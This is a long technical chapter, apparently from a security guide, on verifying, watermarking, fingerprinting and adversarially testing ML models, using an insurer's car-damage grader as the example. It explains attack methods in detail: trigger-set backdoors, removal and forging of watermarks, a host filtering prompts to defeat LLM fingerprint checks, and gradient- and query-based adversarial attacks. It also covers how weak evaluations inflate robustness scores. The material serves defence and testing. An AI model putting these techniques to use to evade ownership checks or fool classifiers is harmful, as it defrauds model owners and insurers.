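Provision 5.2.3-3 requires the insurer to re-run the evaluations. The insurer should start with the maker's own test. If the maker reports 84.0% accuracy on a public set of 10,000 pictures, the insurer should get almost exactly that figure, because it is running the same weights on the same pictures. A result of 79% would mean that the insurer has the wrong file or prepares the pictures differently from the maker, or that the maker exaggerated the accuracy.

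It then tests the model on its own photographs, since good results on general pictures don't guarantee good results on dented cars. Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor, so finding one requires a separate search.

Most of the six checks are impossible for the rented language model because the insurer never receives a file to hash, scan or open. The insurer can ask the supplier for a bill of materials and a fixed version name, and repeat its own evaluation whenever the version changes. It would still have no proof that the supplier runs the same model every day.

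Under provision 5.2.3-2, system operators may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if they can justify the choice in writing. They must also assess the risk, put controls in place to reduce it, and share the documentation with the people who use the system. If the best image model for damaged cars has no signature and no record of its training data, the insurer can still choose it by meeting these requirements, which include sharing the documentation with its claims handlers.

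## Identifying copied models by watermarks and fingerprints

Suppose a contractor leaves with a copy of version 7 of the damage grader, and a rival insurer starts using a model that makes oddly similar mistakes. The insurer's signature on version 7 doesn't help, because a thief can delete it and any fine-tuning changes the hash. The insurer needs to show that the rival's model was copied or derived from its own.

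To check whether a model was copied from its own, a developer can look for a watermark, which it added so that copies can be recognised, or a fingerprint, a feature that its model already had. Either must survive the changes a thief is likely to make and must not appear in models that other people built independently.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) cites two disputes over a model's origin from 2024. The developers of Llama3-V failed to credit the model they had derived it from and withdrew it after outsiders compared the two. In the other case, an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and it turned out to be an internal model that its developer had shared privately.

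### Legal protection

ETSI's traceability report finds that most intellectual property rights are poorly suited to protecting models. A patent is expensive, takes years to obtain and is unlikely to cover the model itself, though it may cover software for a real-world task. Copyright requires creative choices, and assigning grades such as "light damage" hardly involves any. The EU's database right could protect the insurer's archive, but probably not the model's weights, and it applies only if both the owner and the infringer are in the EU. Owners usually rely on trade secret law because it can cover the data, the settings and the model. However, they must show that they adequately guarded the secret, and they have little protection against someone who works it out from a legitimately bought product. It is also unclear whether training a copy on another model's answers is illegal.

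### ETSI's classification of watermarks

ETSI classifies watermarks by several properties, which an owner can treat as a list of choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Access needed to check the mark | Full knowledge (the weights) or zero knowledge (only inputs and outputs) |
| Content | Zero-bit (the mark is present or absent) or multi-bit (the mark carries a message) |
| Method of checking | Static (inspect the weights) or dynamic (observe the behaviour) |
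| Relation to the model | Independent of the model's task or tied to it |
| Time of marking | During or after training |
| Purpose | Identify the owner, identify the user of a copy, or detect changes |

If the rival keeps its model on its own servers, the insurer needs a zero-knowledge watermark, at least until a court orders an inspection. If the insurer licenses the damage grader to three repair chains, it could embed a different number in each copy to identify which copy leaked. The chains could defeat this by averaging the weights of their copies.

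### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a message in one layer of an image model. Such a layer contains many filters, small grids of weights that the model applies across the picture. The method has four steps:

1. The owner averages the filters and writes the result as a list of numbers, v. Averaging removes the effect of the filters' order, as *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) explains.
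2. The owner chooses a message of T bits, b₁ … b_T, and a secret key X, a table of random numbers with one row per bit.
3. The training program minimises L(w) + λR(v) instead of the ordinary loss L(w). The extra term is small when the weights spell out the message.
4. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in v by the matching entry in row j of the key and adds up the results. A total above 0 means 1, and a total below 0 means 0.

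The extra term is

R(v) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln qⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − qⱼ)], where qⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zⱼ))

and zⱼ is the total for row j. Suppose v is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and a row of the key is (−1, 1, 1). The total is 0.1, which reads as 1. If the message needs a 0, q is about 0.525 and should be lower. A training step of size 0.1 on this term moves each weight by 0.0525, giving (0.2525, −0.1525, 0.3475). The total is now −0.0575, which reads as 0.

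A real layer has far more weights, so the program can store many bits by changing them slightly. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that the mark did not significantly affect accuracy in the original experiments, where the unmarked model had an error rate of 8.04%.

The weight λ needs to be chosen carefully. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a standards organisation, tested the method in its May 2026 specification, *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*. With λ at 0.001, 14% of the bits were wrong in one image model and 25% in another. With λ at 0.01, no bits were wrong, and marking lengthened training by about 17%.

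### A secret trigger set

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed a watermark that an owner can check by querying a model. The owner collects pictures unrelated to the model's task, gives each a random label, and trains the model on them alongside the ordinary data. For example, an insurer whose model grades damage might use 100 abstract paintings, each with a random damage grade. To test a suspect model, the insurer submits the paintings and counts how many of the model's grades match the secret ones.

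This kind of watermark is a backdoor that the model's owner plants for its own use. In MPAI's illustration, an unmarked model labels a trigger picture "frog" with 10% confidence, while the marked model labels it "truck" with 97% confidence.

ETSI notes that using unrelated pictures as a watermark should barely affect the model's accuracy, and that an attacker who discovers one picture learns nothing about the others. But these pictures are easy to tell from normal inputs, and the watermark is particularly vulnerable to removal. The owner can instead add a logo or noise to ordinary pictures, or tie the watermark closely to the model's task. The last method, called an entangled watermark, is meant to carry over to extracted copies but can reduce accuracy by up to 20%.

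### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will match some of the labels by luck. If there are 100 key inputs and 10 classes, and each match has a chance of 0.1, the probability of at least m matches is

P = Σₖ₌ₘ¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 100 inputs. The average is 10 matches. For m = 30, P is about 0.000000024, or roughly twice in 100 million cases.

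The formula assumes that the matches are independent. The owner can ensure this by drawing each label separately at random, without reference to the suspect model. Then, even if an unrelated model puts every abstract painting in the same class, only about a tenth of the labels will match. But if the owner gives all 100 pictures the same label, such a model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching every one. ETSI describes both single-label and random-label marks, and the formula fits only those with random labels.

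The threshold also depends on the number of classes. The damage grader has only four grades, so an unrelated model gets 25 matches on average and reaches 30 about 15% of the time. The insurer would need 51 matches for evidence as strong as 30 matches with ten classes.

### Altered answers that mark a copy

A competitor who never gets hold of the file may still extract a copy by training a new model on the damage grader's answers. ETSI describes a defence in which the owner changes a small share of those answers, for example less than 0.5%:

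1. The system picks a few incoming queries and returns a wrong label for each.
2. The owner records those inputs and the false labels.
3. The competitor trains a model on all the answers, including the false ones.
4. The owner submits the recorded inputs to the suspect model and counts the false labels that come back.

The recorded inputs serve as a trigger set that the competitor has trained into its own model. The system should give the same false answer every time it receives the same picture. Otherwise, the competitor could find the altered answers by submitting each picture twice and comparing the results.

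Honest users also get false answers. If repair shops send the insurer 100,000 photographs and it alters 0.5% of the grades, 500 grades will be wrong. That may be acceptable for a free demonstration, but not when the grades determine payments.

ETSI also describes a way to trace stolen data. The owner puts a nearly invisible mark on some of its images and can later detect whether somebody trained a model on them. Marking at least 2% of the training images leaves a significant trace. The model's accuracy should drop only slightly if the share stays below 10%.

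### Fingerprints

An owner can take a fingerprint without changing the model, even after releasing it. MPAI specifies a simple method that requires access to the weights. The owner picks secret positions in the model and records the weights there. To check a suspect model, the owner reads the weights at the same positions and calculates their correlation with the recorded ones.

Other methods need only queries to the suspect model. Two independently trained damage graders will both classify a wreck as severe, but they are likely to give different grades to photographs on the border between moderate and severe damage. A copy tends to have the same border as the original, so the owner looks for inputs close to it and compares the two models' answers.

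The insurer built its grader from a public image model. If the rival fine-tuned the same model, the two graders will have similar weights even if nobody stole anything. The insurer should therefore train several control graders from the same public weights on different photographs, and keep only the features of version 7 that the controls lack.

Sources use the term "fingerprint" differently. MPAI uses it only for methods that do not change the model's weights, but *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) also applies it to marks that an owner inserts into the model. ETSI lists fingerprints as a type of watermark. A contract should therefore specify whether the supplier may alter the model.

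### Tracing language models to their parents

The insurer might also want to know whether its rented language model descends from a public one with a known defect. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses only queries. The tester sends random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compares the first token each produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the tester concludes that the suspect descends from that parent.

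On two collections with a total of more than 600 models, using 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of all descendants, and 90–95% of the descendants it reported were genuine. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false accusations. For example, if the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 33% of prompts and with the nearest control on 30%, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time with 1,000 prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the figure falls to 0.6% and the test reports a descendant, even though the suspect and the possible parent may only have learned from similar text.

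The choice of controls also matters. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the reported descendants in the more varied collection were false positives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to several ancestors at once, using 455 models with family trees up to three levels deep.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant. They therefore tested for traces of the order in which the owner's model was trained on its data, which an independent model could match only by chance. Language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones, so the owner measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training text and checks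 whether texts from late in the training run score higher. If the owner shuffled the texts at random before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

The tests covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The owner has to keep a record of the training order, and needs either the suspect model's token probabilities or enough of its answers to estimate them.

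If the weights are available, the owner can compare the models' hidden units, the intermediate values that a layer calculates. The numbering of these units is arbitrary, so in two independently trained models, unit 17 of one might most resemble unit 803 of the other. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 usually still most resembles unit 17 of the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to identify all 69 related pairs among 21 models, and also confirmed that Miqu derives from Meta's Llama 2.

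A thief can defeat the simplest version of this test by renumbering the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that first matches up similar units. It still identified related models after renumbering, and even after someone had retrained whole layers, but unlike the simplest version, it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also derives fingerprints from a model's weights, and reports that they stayed stable under fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. These are ordinary changes, so the result does not show that the fingerprints would survive deliberate attempts to disguise a model.

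### Removing a mark or avoiding the check

MPAI measured how well marks survive common changes to a model. The table gives its results for ResNet8, a small model that sorts images into ten classes. Pruning means setting the smallest weights to zero. Each "rise in error" is relative to the marked model before the change.

| Change | Message in weights: wrong bits | Rise in error | Trigger set: labels matched | Rise in error |
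|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more passes through the training data | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 0% | 3.1% | 95% | 16% |
| Pruning 50% of the weights | 0% | 73% | 30% | 161% |
| Quantizing to 4 bits per weight | 0% | 13% | 54% | 39% |
| Quantizing to 2 bits per weight | 0% | 345% | 12% | 249% |

The message in the weights survived every change, while the trigger set failed only after the model had become much worse. MPAI requires 40% of the trigger labels to match, yet it reports the mark as found in every row, including the two with matches of 30% and 12%, which fail its own rule. However, a thief gains little from erasing a mark this way if the model's error rate more than doubles.

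The fine-tuning result is limited evidence because the extra training barely changed the model. Fine-tuning for a new task is a harder test. When the insurer turned a general image model into a damage grader, it replaced the original classes with four damage grades, so the model could no longer return a trigger label such as "truck".

MPAI did not test distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. If the new model starts from random weights, a message in the old weights doesn't carry over. The new model is also unlikely to learn a trigger set if nobody submits the trigger pictures during distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled language model as independent because their tests detect shared starting weights. An owner who mainly fears distillation should consider altered answers or entangled watermarks.

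Tools for removing backdoors can also remove watermarks based on trigger sets. ETSI cites one such tool, neural laundering, that worked against two well-known watermarks of this kind. A customer who cleans a purchased model for security reasons could accidentally erase the owner's watermark.

A thief who offers the model as an online service can block the check without removing the mark, so a failed check doesn't prove that the model wasn't copied. For example, the service could detect abstract paintings and return a random grade for each. Nasery and colleagues tested ten language-model fingerprinting schemes against a host that holds the weights and knows the method but not the secret keys. They completely defeated most of the schemes by filtering odd prompts or suppressing suspicious answers, with little loss in the model's usefulness.

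### False claims and evidence to fix in advance

A thief can also claim to be the owner. If he has a copy of the model, he can feed it 100 odd pictures, write down its answers, and present them as his own trigger set. All 100 will match. The usual calculation of how unlikely the matches are by chance doesn't apply, because he chose the labels after seeing the model's answers.

Someone making a false ownership claim can forge a message in the weights just as easily. If a row of their invented key gives a 1 where they want a 0, they change the sign of every number in that row. ETSI calls such false claims ambiguity attacks, and also warns that a thief may add a second watermark or try to reconstruct the owner's.

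The best defence is for the insurer to commit to its evidence before anyone outside gets access to the model. It calculates

C = H(keys, labels, test rule, hash of the model, r)

where H is a cryptographic hash function and r is a long random number that stops others from guessing the contents. It then has an independent service timestamp C. In a dispute, the insurer reveals the contents, and an expert recalculates C to confirm that they haven't changed since that date. A thief could make a commitment of his own, but only after he obtained the model, so his would have the later date.

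The test rule should state the number of queries and the threshold, so the insurer can't lower the threshold after seeing the result. ETSI also suggests deriving the labels from a hash of the key inputs. If each label depends on the whole set of inputs, a forger can't choose labels to fit the model, but he can keep changing a few pixels until enough labels match the model's outputs. With ten classes, he would need about 40 million attempts to reach a threshold of 30 matches, which is feasible for a computer, but more than 10³³ to reach a threshold of 60.

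The insurer should also keep:

- several separate trigger sets, each with its own commitment, because revealing one lets a thief block it
- an unmarked version of the model, which a thief who only has the marked one would find hard to produce
- the training order, random seeds and intermediate weights
- the results of the same test on unrelated damage graders
- access logs and confidentiality agreements, which a trade secret claim would need

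ETSI says a formal system for registering and verifying watermarks may cost too much, and that watermarks will probably remain an informal way to detect misuse. A match would give the insurer a reason to ask a court to have an expert inspect the rival's weights and training records.

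## Generating test inputs that make a model fail

The insurer tests each version of the damage grader on photos it kept out of training, which measures the error rate on the photos customers normally send. But a fraudster can choose or alter a photo, so a security tester has to search for inputs that make the model fail.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes more than 20 ways to generate test inputs that make a model fail. It covers only single machine-learning components, such as the damage grader. ETSI notes that the links between components also need testing, but the report does not cover them. A tester who followed only this report would not discover that the web form accepts the same photograph for two claims. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from a different committee, also covers integration and operation.

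### Fuzzing, metamorphic testing and differential testing

ETSI describes four families of test, three of which come from conventional software.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, it keeps an altered input that makes the program run new lines of code, and alters that input further. This doesn't work directly on the damage grader, because almost every photograph runs the same code. The version for neural networks looks for new internal behaviour instead:

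1. The fuzzer takes a stored photograph and adds random noise, up to a limit the tester sets.
2. It runs the model and records the activations, the intermediate values inside the network.
3. If these are far enough from the nearest ones already on record, it stores the new photograph for further alteration.
4. The tester examines any photograph that produces a wrong or invalid output.

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. ETSI's example is the sine function, for which sin x = sin(x + 2π). Someone who has no idea what sin 1 is can still run a program on 1 and on 1 + 2π, and has found a fault if the results differ by more than rounding. For the damage grader, the insurer might use these relations:

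| Change to the photograph | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Mirror it from left to right | Same grade |
| Rotate it by 3 degrees | Same grade |
| Crop away the street behind the car | Same grade |
| Add a second dent | Same grade or a higher one |

ETSI warns that such relations can be hard to find and usually apply to only one kind of problem. The mirror rule, for instance, would be wrong for a model that reads number plates.

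Differential testing uses a second system as a reference. The insurer could train another grader from a different public model, run both on the same photographs and keep those on which the two graders disagree. ETSI also describes a method that searches for disagreements by following the gradients of both models. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so an assessor has to look at each case. Differential testing also misses errors that the models share, as they may if both learned from the same falsely graded photographs.

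The fourth family in ETSI's report is adversarial attacks, which calculate a small change to the input that makes the model's output wrong. Most of the report's test-design chapter is about these attacks.

### Distances and budgets

To call a change small, a tester needs a way to measure it. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, and δ = x′ − x the list of changes to its colour values. There are three common distances:

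- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, maxᵢ |δᵢ|.

For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), L0 is 2, L2 is 0.05 and L∞ is 0.04. Adding a black sticker to a white bumper gives a low L0 and a high L∞, because it changes a few pixels a lot. Slightly brightening the whole photograph gives a high L0 and a low L∞.

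The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change a test allows, measured by a stated distance. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale them to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every value change by up to 8 on the original scale. If a supplier says its model is "robust" without giving a distance and a budget, the insurer can't tell what the supplier tested.

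### A small example worked by hand

Suppose a classifier sees only three numbers per car and calculates

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

A score above 0 means light damage, and a score below 0 means severe damage. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the car has light damage.

A fraudster who can change each number by at most 0.1 should lower the numbers with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. This gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) and a score of 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.1, so the classifier now labels the damage as severe.

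Changing every input by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 6ε. The score reaches 0 when ε = 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083, so the class flips just beyond that, and no smaller L∞ change can flip it. With the L2 distance, the nearest point on the boundary is 0.5/√(2² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 0.134 away. With L0, changing one input is enough, since raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.167 flips the class.

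Random noise is much less effective. If the fraudster moved each number by 0.1 in a random direction, only one of the eight possible combinations would flip the class. The difference grows with the number of values in the input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gave them all weights of equal size, the worst-case change would move the score about 388 times (√150,528) as far as typical random noise with the same limit on the change to each value. This is why a change too faint to notice can alter a grade, and a model that passes a fuzzing test with random noise can still fail against an attacker.

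### Three attacks with full knowledge

A real image model has no short list of weights to read off, but a tester who has a copy of the model can calculate the gradient of its loss. The tester keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the image, rather than with respect to the weights as in training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. Let y be the correct grade. To get any wrong grade, the tester calculates

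x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

where "sign" turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0. Every colour value therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. To get a particular grade t, the tester lowers the loss for that grade instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), t))

FGSM gives exactly the answer above on the three-number classifier, but it can overshoot when the function is curved. Suppose the score along one direction is 0.06 − 4δ + 40δ², and a negative score means the model is wrong. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1, where the score is 0.06 again and the model is still right. A much smaller change of δ = 0.02 would have worked, since the score there is −0.004.

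Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, or outside the valid colour range, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from the new picture.

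In a formula, with P for the correction in step 3:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₖ; w), y)))

The tester has to choose α well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD, which chooses α automatically. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best picture so far.

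The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen grade, with no fixed budget. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term is the distance from the original picture. The second uses a function g that is 0 or less once the model gives the target grade. One suitable g is the highest score among the other grades minus the target grade's score. If c is too small, the picture stays close to the original but the grade doesn't change, and if c is too large, the picture changes more than necessary. The tester tries several values of c and keeps the picture closest to the original that still gets the target grade.

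ETSI states that this attack always succeeds because it has no upper limit on the change, but the search can fail if the gradient is flat. When the search works, the success rate is of little use, since almost any photograph will become a "write-off" if it changes enough. The more useful measure is the distance, which is how much the photograph had to change. The insurer would have reason to worry if the median change were too small for an assessor to see, but not if it made the picture look like a different car.

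### Two attacks with zero knowledge

A tester who can't see the weights can estimate the gradient from the model's answers. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, changes one value i at a time, up and down by a tiny amount h:

slopeᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score under attack, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. In the three-number example, raising and lowering x₁ by h = 0.01 gives scores of 0.52 and 0.48. The estimated slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which is the hidden weight.

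Estimating each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for a picture with 150,528 values would take more than 300,000 queries, and the attack needs many gradients. ZOO uses fewer queries by working on randomly chosen values, favouring the important ones, and by searching a smaller version of the picture first.

The Square Attack works without estimating gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels within the budget, gets new scores from the model, and keeps the change if the correct grade's score has fallen relative to the others. It then tries another square, and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong grade.

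Both attacks need scores. If the model returns only a grade, a tester can use the boundary attack. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the model grades wrongly and moves it towards the original while keeping the grade wrong.

These attacks are less of a threat through the insurer's web form than in a laboratory, because a customer would have to submit thousands of photographs and the insurer doesn't show customers the scores. They would become practical if the insurer offered repair shops an automatic grading service that returned scores and didn't limit queries.

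### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even if the two have different designs or training data. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create an adversarial image, and submit only that image to the target model.

ETSI cites several explanations from research for why attacks transfer between models. For example, models may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, or their gradients may point in similar directions. The three-number classifier illustrates the effect of gradient direction. The attack on it also works on a second classifier with weights (1.5, −3, 1.5), which gives the original input a score of 0.3 and the altered input −0.3. The attack fails on a third classifier with weights (1, 2, −1), which gives them 0.8 and 1.0, because the change moves the score further from the boundary.

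The insurer made the damage grader by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download, so a fraudster's substitute could have gradients very similar to the grader's. To test for this, the insurer can have a tester fine-tune the public model on a few thousand photographs of damaged cars from outside the archive, attack that copy, and submit the results to the real grader. If few attacks transfer, that result applies only to this substitute, and a fraudster may build a better one.

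Because adversarial examples can transfer between models, it is also worth keeping a database of them and testing every new version of a model against it. But ETSI cautions that a system must not be designed to recognise the test examples. Otherwise, a supplier could store the right answers to a public test set and pass without making the model more secure.

### Choosing a method

A table in ETSI's report rates 20 techniques for generating adversarial examples by the computation and queries they need, the quality of the examples (how close they are to the original inputs), and their ability to make the model output a chosen label. The choices below draw on those ratings and the report's descriptions of the techniques.

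| Tester can see | Goal | Method | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Quick check during development | FGSM | One step, but crude examples |
| Weights | Any wrong grade within a budget | Auto-PGD | Many steps, but no step size to choose |
| Weights | Smallest change to any wrong grade | Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) | Very close examples |
| Weights | Smallest change to a chosen grade | Carlini-Wagner | Very close examples, but slow |
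| Scores | Any wrong grade within a budget | Square Attack | Often thousands of queries |
| Scores | A chosen grade | ZOO | Slow, with very many queries |
| Grade only | Small change to any wrong grade | Boundary attack | Many queries |
| Grade only | Realistic change | Rotation and shifting | Cheap, because there are only three settings to try |
| Nothing during the attack | Imitate an outsider | Substitute model | Depends on transfer |

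ETSI's table and text disagree in several places. The most important disagreement is about the Square Attack, whose query efficiency is "low" in the table and "high" in the text. The text is more credible, because Croce and Hein also report that the attack beats other zero-knowledge methods on query efficiency, and the paper that introduced it has "query-efficient" in its title. A tester who relied on the table might reject the best option for a service that charges per query.

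The table also lists FGSM only as a targeted method, though the text gives formulas for both targeted and untargeted attacks. It rates GenAttack, which breeds adversarial examples with a genetic algorithm, below ZOO for query efficiency, though according to the text GenAttack can reduce the number of queries. It gives SPSA, another gradient-estimating method, a high quality rating, though the text describes its examples as often worse than those from other attacks. The table is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the insurer should time the shortlisted methods on its own model.

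The insurer should test the damage grader with full knowledge of the model, even though customers don't have it, because that finds more failures for the same effort. The tests should also target the grading errors that would cost the insurer money. A fraudster gains when the model grades light damage as severe, but not when it grades severe damage as moderate. An untargeted test would count both as successful attacks.

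### How a weak attack makes a model look secure

Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that no attack in the test makes it misclassify. A weak attack causes fewer errors, so the model looks more robust. In a test on 50 pictures in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the same model has a robust accuracy of 58% against a simple PGD attack and 52% against two versions of Auto-PGD.

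One cause is a masked gradient, which hides the direction of attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a model gives the correct grade a score of 12 and its nearest rival 10. Considering only these two grades, the probability of the correct one is about 0.88. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the model still gives the same grade for every picture, but the gap between the two scores is now 200. The rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at normal precision rounds to 0. The calculated gradient of the usual loss is then also 0, so PGD has no direction to follow.

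Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model. The model classified 81.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and still 79.7% after Auto-PGD altered them using the usual loss. They then used a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change that ratio. With this loss, accuracy on the altered pictures fell to 41.2%.

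Too few steps can have the same effect. ETSI cites a rule of thumb that gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 colour levels, while Croce and Hein use 100. But more steps don't make up for a bad step size. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, it tended to stall at a worse result than Auto-PGD reached.

The third cause is an attack that isn't adapted to the defence. If a defence adds random noise inside the model, the gradient points in a slightly different direction on each run. A tester can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 runs and cut one randomised model's robust accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, the tester can run that step normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

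Some signs that an attack isn't working properly are easy to check. An attack that uses only the model's output scores shouldn't beat one that uses its weights. A larger perturbation budget shouldn't make a model look more robust. If the budget is large enough to turn every photograph into a grey rectangle, a working attack should reduce robust accuracy to about chance or below.

### AutoAttack and the current leaderboard

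To make evaluations comparable, Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB and the Square Attack into AutoAttack. It has no settings for the tester to tune, and it counts a picture as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. In 2020 they ran it on 49 published models with no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those.

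The table gives their results for three models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each figure is robust accuracy, and each row has the name of the model's lead developer.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
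| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Madry's model uses adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples generated during training correctly. The four attacks give roughly the same result on it. On Xiao's model, FAB was ineffective, and the Square Attack did better than every attack with access to the weights, which is a clear sign of masked gradients. A developer who tested Pang's model with only the usual loss would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy, although the model has no robustness.

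These results are historical, but developers still use AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to submitted models and records a lower score if an attack adapted to a particular defence produces one. The leaderboard excludes defences that tend only to hinder gradient-based attacks, such as models with random behaviour.

In late 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 was 65.87%. In spring 2026, it was 73.71%, for a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). That model classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. An ordinary model on the list classifies 94.78% of them correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.00%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

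The model in second place on CIFAR-10 shows why adapted attacks still matter. Its developers added a defence called MeanSparse to the leading model, and the result scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the defence. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the MeanSparse model's score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls the MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10 and quotes the higher figure. A buyer should ask for a model's lowest score under any attack.

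Shortcuts can also raise a score slightly. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test pictures and left out one of AutoAttack's four components. The paper says its figures are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard.

### Pixel changes and real fraud

Most fraudsters probably won't calculate gradients. They can instead generate a picture of a wrecked car, reuse a photograph from an old claim, or photograph a scratch so that a shadow makes it look like a dent. None of these methods has to stay within an L∞ budget. On this view, a test with a budget of 8/255 measures resistance to an attack that the insurer may never face.

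The distances also match human judgement poorly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can produce a large L2 or L∞ distance, though nobody would notice, and a change within the budget can make a picture unrecognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that people also failed to classify many of the adversarial pictures that its best model got wrong. Some of the apparent failures on the leaderboard therefore come from invalid tests. Such tests are more likely with the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 than with the insurer's photographs, where a change of 8 colour levels would seldom hide a dent.

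But the objection is weaker for the insurer than for many other users. Someone who wants to fool a camera on the street has to print a pattern that works from different angles and in different light. The insurer's customers upload files, so they control every pixel. The web form may resize and compress each picture, which can destroy a fine pattern, but an attacker who knows this can account for those steps when computing the pattern. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because others can use that person's software.

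Pixel attacks also let testers run thousands of automated tests without an assessor, because a small enough change doesn't alter the visible damage and the original grade still applies. The results are better read as a measure of how fragile the model is under worst-case changes than as a forecast of fraud.

A model trained to resist pixel attacks can still fail on ordinary distortions such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three trained to resist pixel attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Such training helps on average across the full set of distortions, but it could make a grader worse for an insurer that receives many photographs taken in fog.

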